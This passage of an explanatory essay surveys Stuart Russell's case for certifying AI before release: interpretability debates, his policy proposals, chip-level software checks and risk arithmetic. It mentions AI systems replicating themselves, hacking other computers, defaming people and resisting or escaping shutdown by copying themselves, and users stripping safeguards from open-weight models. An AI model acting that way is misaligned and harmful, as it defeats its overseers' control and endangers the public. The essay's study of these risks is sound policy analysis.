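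The strongest challenge comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers long thought that single neurons were hopeless to study because each one mixed unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have too few neurons and store several concepts on each, so researchers trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's workings can be described as compactly with ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

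In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. The blogger testingthewaters reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that a second Goodfire post found that most neurons do only one job.

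If this is right, Russell's 2023 statement that the internals of these systems are "largely impossible to understand" is out of date. But researchers could understand most neurons and still miss something important about how the system works as a whole. Sceptics quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) include Chris Potts of Stanford, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who said researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

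A safety case would also have to cover rare behaviour. testingthewaters also cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That average increase is small, but the removed activations might matter a great deal in an unusual situation. The Go work illustrates the problem. Wang and colleagues located a few places in KataGo's network that seemed to be linked to the ring weakness, but later versions still lost to new kinds of ring.

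### The designs he prefers

Russell would rather build systems that come with guarantees than search for guarantees afterwards. He recommended four lines of research to the Senate:

- **Learning human preferences**, including assistance games.
- **Formal oracles**, which can reach conclusions only through sound logical or probabilistic reasoning.
- **Well-founded AI**, which consists of parts with definite meanings, so that engineers can work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts.
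- **Formal methods**, the branch of computer science that proves that software does what its specification requires.

In 2023 none of these alternatives was close to replacing LLMs. Russell wrote that assistance games were far from ready to be a template that regulators could require. He told CNN that by some estimates fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this approach, while tens of billions of dollars were going into the standard one.

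Hard problems would remain even with more money. Valid reasoning from a false premise can give a false answer, so a formal oracle needs accurate knowledge as well as good logic. Proving that software is harmless requires a precise definition of harm. KataGo also shows the risk of systems that are only partly intelligible. How it searches through possible moves is well understood, but it relies on a neural network to judge positions, and the network misjudged the rings of stones.

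In October 2026 Russell told The Information that perfect alignment was unattainable, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). By perfect alignment he meant machines that know exactly what people want and help them get it. He said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

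Russell's claim that large language models cannot be shown to be safe follows from his theory, though the headlines made it sound like despair. A machine in an assistance game never needs a complete account of what people want, because it keeps learning and lets them correct it. He also doesn't think people have to agree about values before machines can be safe. In a reply printed in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he wrote that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma.

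## What does he ask governments to do, and how have his demands changed?

Before ChatGPT, Russell asked governments to ban autonomous weapons and to open up social media companies' data, but he had no rule to propose for general-purpose AI. Since 2023 he has asked them to keep AI systems off the market until developers show that the systems are safe.

### Weapons and data

Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that a law requiring AI to be safe and controllable would have little force, because nobody had defined those words precisely or worked out how engineers could meet the requirement. He expected regulation to follow once researchers had a proven method. He also doubted that a ban on general-purpose AI research would work, because much of the progress happened on whiteboards and nobody knew in advance which equations to prohibit.

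Governments could ban a type of weapon without solving any of this. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. Fortson describes how palm-sized drones carrying explosives hunt down student protesters and congressmen in the film. Russell was worried about scale, because a small group can launch as many drones as it can afford if nobody has to steer each one. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) discusses such swarms as a potential weapon of mass destruction.

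He has kept up his campaign against autonomous weapons. In 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that no device designed to cause physical harm should be under a computer's control, a rule that would also cover civilian devices such as an armed doorbell camera. He admitted that a general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, but a narrower agreement to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons seemed within reach, since the United States and China had both said they wanted this.

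In 2022, he also asked for access to social media companies' data so that researchers could test whether recommendation software changes what users want.

### From the pause letter to the Senate

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that Russell had signed. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time agreeing on safety protocols, but no major lab paused. According to the World Economic Forum, Russell and his co-signers wanted "regulation with teeth", and he thought developers should do more than advise users against dangerous prompts.

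In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, which was easier for them because it did not commit signatories to any action.

Russell set out a detailed programme on 25 July 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee with Bengio and Amodei. Four days earlier, leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Senator Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal already favoured licences and a new regulator, while Senator Josh Hawley doubted that Congress would act, given its record on social media.

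In his written testimony, Russell asked the government to:

- license AI providers and register their systems, their hardware and possibly their large training runs;
- give people an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine;
- make providers include a way to shut down a system and all its copies, and use it if, for example, the system starts replicating itself;
- remove any system from the market that replicates itself, breaks into other computers, defames real people or helps someone make biological weapons;
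- create an agency that can write new rules without waiting for Congress.

He wanted an agency because the technology was moving faster than legislation. The European Union had already had to add a section to its draft AI Act to deal with LLMs. He also called for an international coordinating body and a research organisation similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Providers would have to prove that their systems met the rules. Without a criterion for existential risk, these rules were only minimum requirements, and a system could meet them all and still be dangerous. He expected the rules to work partly by changing incentives, since a company that could lose its product would have to learn how to predict and control it. In his 2019 book, researchers were to find a method that governments could then require, but he now wanted governments to start by setting rules that pushed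 companies to find one.

Taken literally, the rule on defamation would have removed ChatGPT from the market. Russell's examples include an American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor whom it falsely accused of bribery. OpenAI could make such errors rarer but could not promise to eliminate them. A workable rule would need to set a tolerable error rate, and Russell didn't propose one.

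### From prohibition to certification

In October 2025 Russell joined about 800 people in calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it simply required adequate safety measures. That describes the need for scientific agreement well, but the public could refuse even a system that scientists had shown to be safe. The call also went further than his position in 2019, when he thought a research ban would be unenforceable. By 2025, however, the most advanced systems needed enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than equations on a whiteboard.

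Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. Russell blamed their investors, according to Whitworth in the December 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He also described a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he didn't name. This person thought that only governments could end the race between companies, and that they would do so only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

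Russell took this complaint to a summit in India in February 2026. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported that he accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity. But he also said that they wanted to disarm and couldn't do it "unilaterally", so he put the responsibility on governments. Three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from companies, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (2026).

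That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. Russell rejected the comparison in the *Guardian*, InternetUA reported. He returned to his own comparison with aircraft, which need a government certificate before they enter service, however long the tests take. He said that slowing down for a fixed time would be like Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He repeated his call for mandatory certification in October.

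The 2023 pause letter is open to some of the same criticism, since it set a six-month minimum without saying what a lab had to prove before resuming. Russell also noticed that his position was closer to Amodei's than the safety car comparison suggested, because Amodei's essay included a rule requiring safety certificates for models that reach a certain level of capability.

### How small must the risk be?

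Russell told Whitworth that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is "one in ten million per year", a certificate should guarantee that the chance of extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Whitworth lists estimates of 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Amodei. On these numbers the gap is much larger than Russell said, because 10% is 10 million times one in 100 million, and 25% is 250 million times one in a billion.

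The likely reason is that the figures cover different periods. In the interview Russell attached "per year" only to the meltdown, but in September 2026 he gave his limit for losing control of superintelligent AI as about one in 100 million a year. The executives' estimates are totals with no stated period. If a total risk *P* is spread evenly over *T* years, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*):

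| Total risk | Spread over | Risk per year | Times above 1 in 100 million | Times above 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 1.0% | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 2.9 million |

Spreading 10% over ten to a hundred years gives the same range as Russell's for the less strict limit. He did not show his working, so the match may be a coincidence.

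The executives' figures are guesses, and they don't all measure the same thing. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction, but UnHerd (2026) reports that the campaigners behind a British bill to prohibit superintelligence present 10–25% as the chance that AI "ends all human life". The estimates also concern future AI, so they don't show that today's chatbots are a million times too dangerous. But Russell's conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far too high. If Pichai's 10% is a thousand times too high and we spread the remaining risk over a century, the yearly risk is one in a million, which is still 100 times Russell's limit.

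### Chips that check their software

Developers can ignore a certification requirement, and Russell told the Senate that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible, so he proposed controlling the hardware instead. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and governments could require those chips to reject software that fails a safety check.

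The simplest check is a digital signature. An authorised developer computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it with a secret key, and the chip verifies the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one of a model's parameters changes the fingerprint, so the chip would reject a model if someone had removed its safeguards. However, a signature shows only who approved the software, and somebody has to decide who may sign.

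Russell prefers a method called proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula published in 1997:

1. A regulator or chip maker states an exact rule, such as that a program must never write outside its own part of the computer's memory.
2. The developer supplies the program together with a mathematical proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The chip checks each step of the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

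Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the chip can check it without relying on the developer's word. Russell wants computers to run only software they have verified as safe, whereas today's computers run anything they have not identified as malicious.

The method works for rules about memory because programmers can state them exactly. Nobody can yet state "never helps anyone make a virus" that precisely. A developer could prove that the fairly short program running an LLM stays within its memory limits, even if the LLM's parameters contain instructions for making a nerve agent. Signatures don't require exact rules about behavior, but an approved general-purpose program might load an unapproved model as ordinary data, so the chip would have to detect that too.

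Open-weight models have made this proposal more urgent. In 2023 Russell gave their spread as a reason to regulate quickly. By November 2026 he was telling the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year they could become as dangerous as giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He said users could remove the safeguards and get help making biological weapons. He again suggested building an unremovable security lock into every chip.

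If he is right about the danger, the lock would come too late for the first dangerous models, because manufacturers would need time to design it and the chips they have already sold would keep working without it. It could still restrict later models that need newer hardware. Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. He had already demanded a way to shut down every copy in 2023, but he now also assumes that the system may resist.

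### Objections and replies

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long called warnings of extinction doom-saying. He and Russell have both used aircraft as an analogy, but to argue opposite points. LeCun said that worrying now about how to control superhuman AI is like worrying in 1925 about airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Russell replied in his book that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a chain reaction. Russell is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he thinks people can build a safe superintelligence.

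At least one of the rules Russell proposed in 2023, a ban on AI systems breaking into other computers, no longer looks premature. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on firms such as Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. But the companies had not yet released the models involved, so certification before release would have come too late. Aviation regulators also require permission for test flights, and AI regulators would need a similar requirement for risky experiments.

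Another objection is that regulation would hold back innovation. Russell told the Senate that American restaurants need about ten permits to open, yet around 50,000 open every year. The comparison is weak because inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like. Delay could also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and about 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, the same number we would expect from a 1 in 13,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. By this crude count, which ignores future generations, Russell's limit is too strict. But a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%.

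Opponents also say that regulation would let China win. Russell answers that China already makes companies submit AI systems to rigorous government testing. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still compete. But Chinese regulators have concentrated on chatbots' output, and passing their tests does not show that people can control a system. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that China's success with open-weight models makes it futile to keep AI secret or pledge to scale back its deployment. Russell agrees that software spreads, which is why he wants controls on chips, but these controls would require cooperation from every country that can make advanced chips.

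The missing safety criterion is the most serious difficulty. Aviation authorities expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the reliability of the parts. Nobody can make such an estimate for LLMs, because they are opaque. If regulators enforced Russell's limit, they would have to refuse the most advanced models until researchers found a better theory. If they accepted ordinary tests instead, a certificate would mean much less than it does for an aircraft. Russell accepts that models would be refused, and says humanity has the right to stop an unacceptably dangerous technology even after companies have spent trillions of dollars on it.

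Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put more effort into limiting the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An experiment Russell described to the Senate shows why it could help. Within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to MIT students and named companies unlikely to screen DNA orders. A law requiring every company to screen its orders would help against any chatbot, including an open-weight one that nobody can recall. Resilience is less useful against a superintelligence that works around people's defences, the case Russell worries about most. But governments can start building it without agreeing on a safety criterion.

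### What the law requires

Current laws mostly make developers disclose and manage risks. They do not make them prove that their most powerful models are safe:

| Russell's demand | Closest requirement in the EU, California, New York or Illinois |
|---|---|
| Registration and licences | New York registers large frontier developers, but does not license them |
| Right to know one is talking to a machine | The EU requires this unless it is obvious |
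| Proof of safety before release | The EU will require checks for high-risk uses such as hiring, but no government approval of frontier models |
| Removal of unsafe systems | The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model |
| Ability to shut down every copy | The EU will require a way to stop high-risk systems, but not one that reaches every copy |
| Safety checks in chips | None |

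The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that from January 2027 New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and allows 15 days for reports. Illinois comes closer to outside scrutiny because it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). But an audit can confirm that a company followed its own framework without showing that its model is safe.

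The EU's checks before sale come closest to the burden of proof Russell asks for, though companies can do many of these checks themselves. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Some American politicians now want to go further. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) has called for a federal agency, certification before release and criminal penalties for companies that release uncertified models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until federal safeguards are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). President Trump opposes stricter regulation and has called fears of catastrophe fake.
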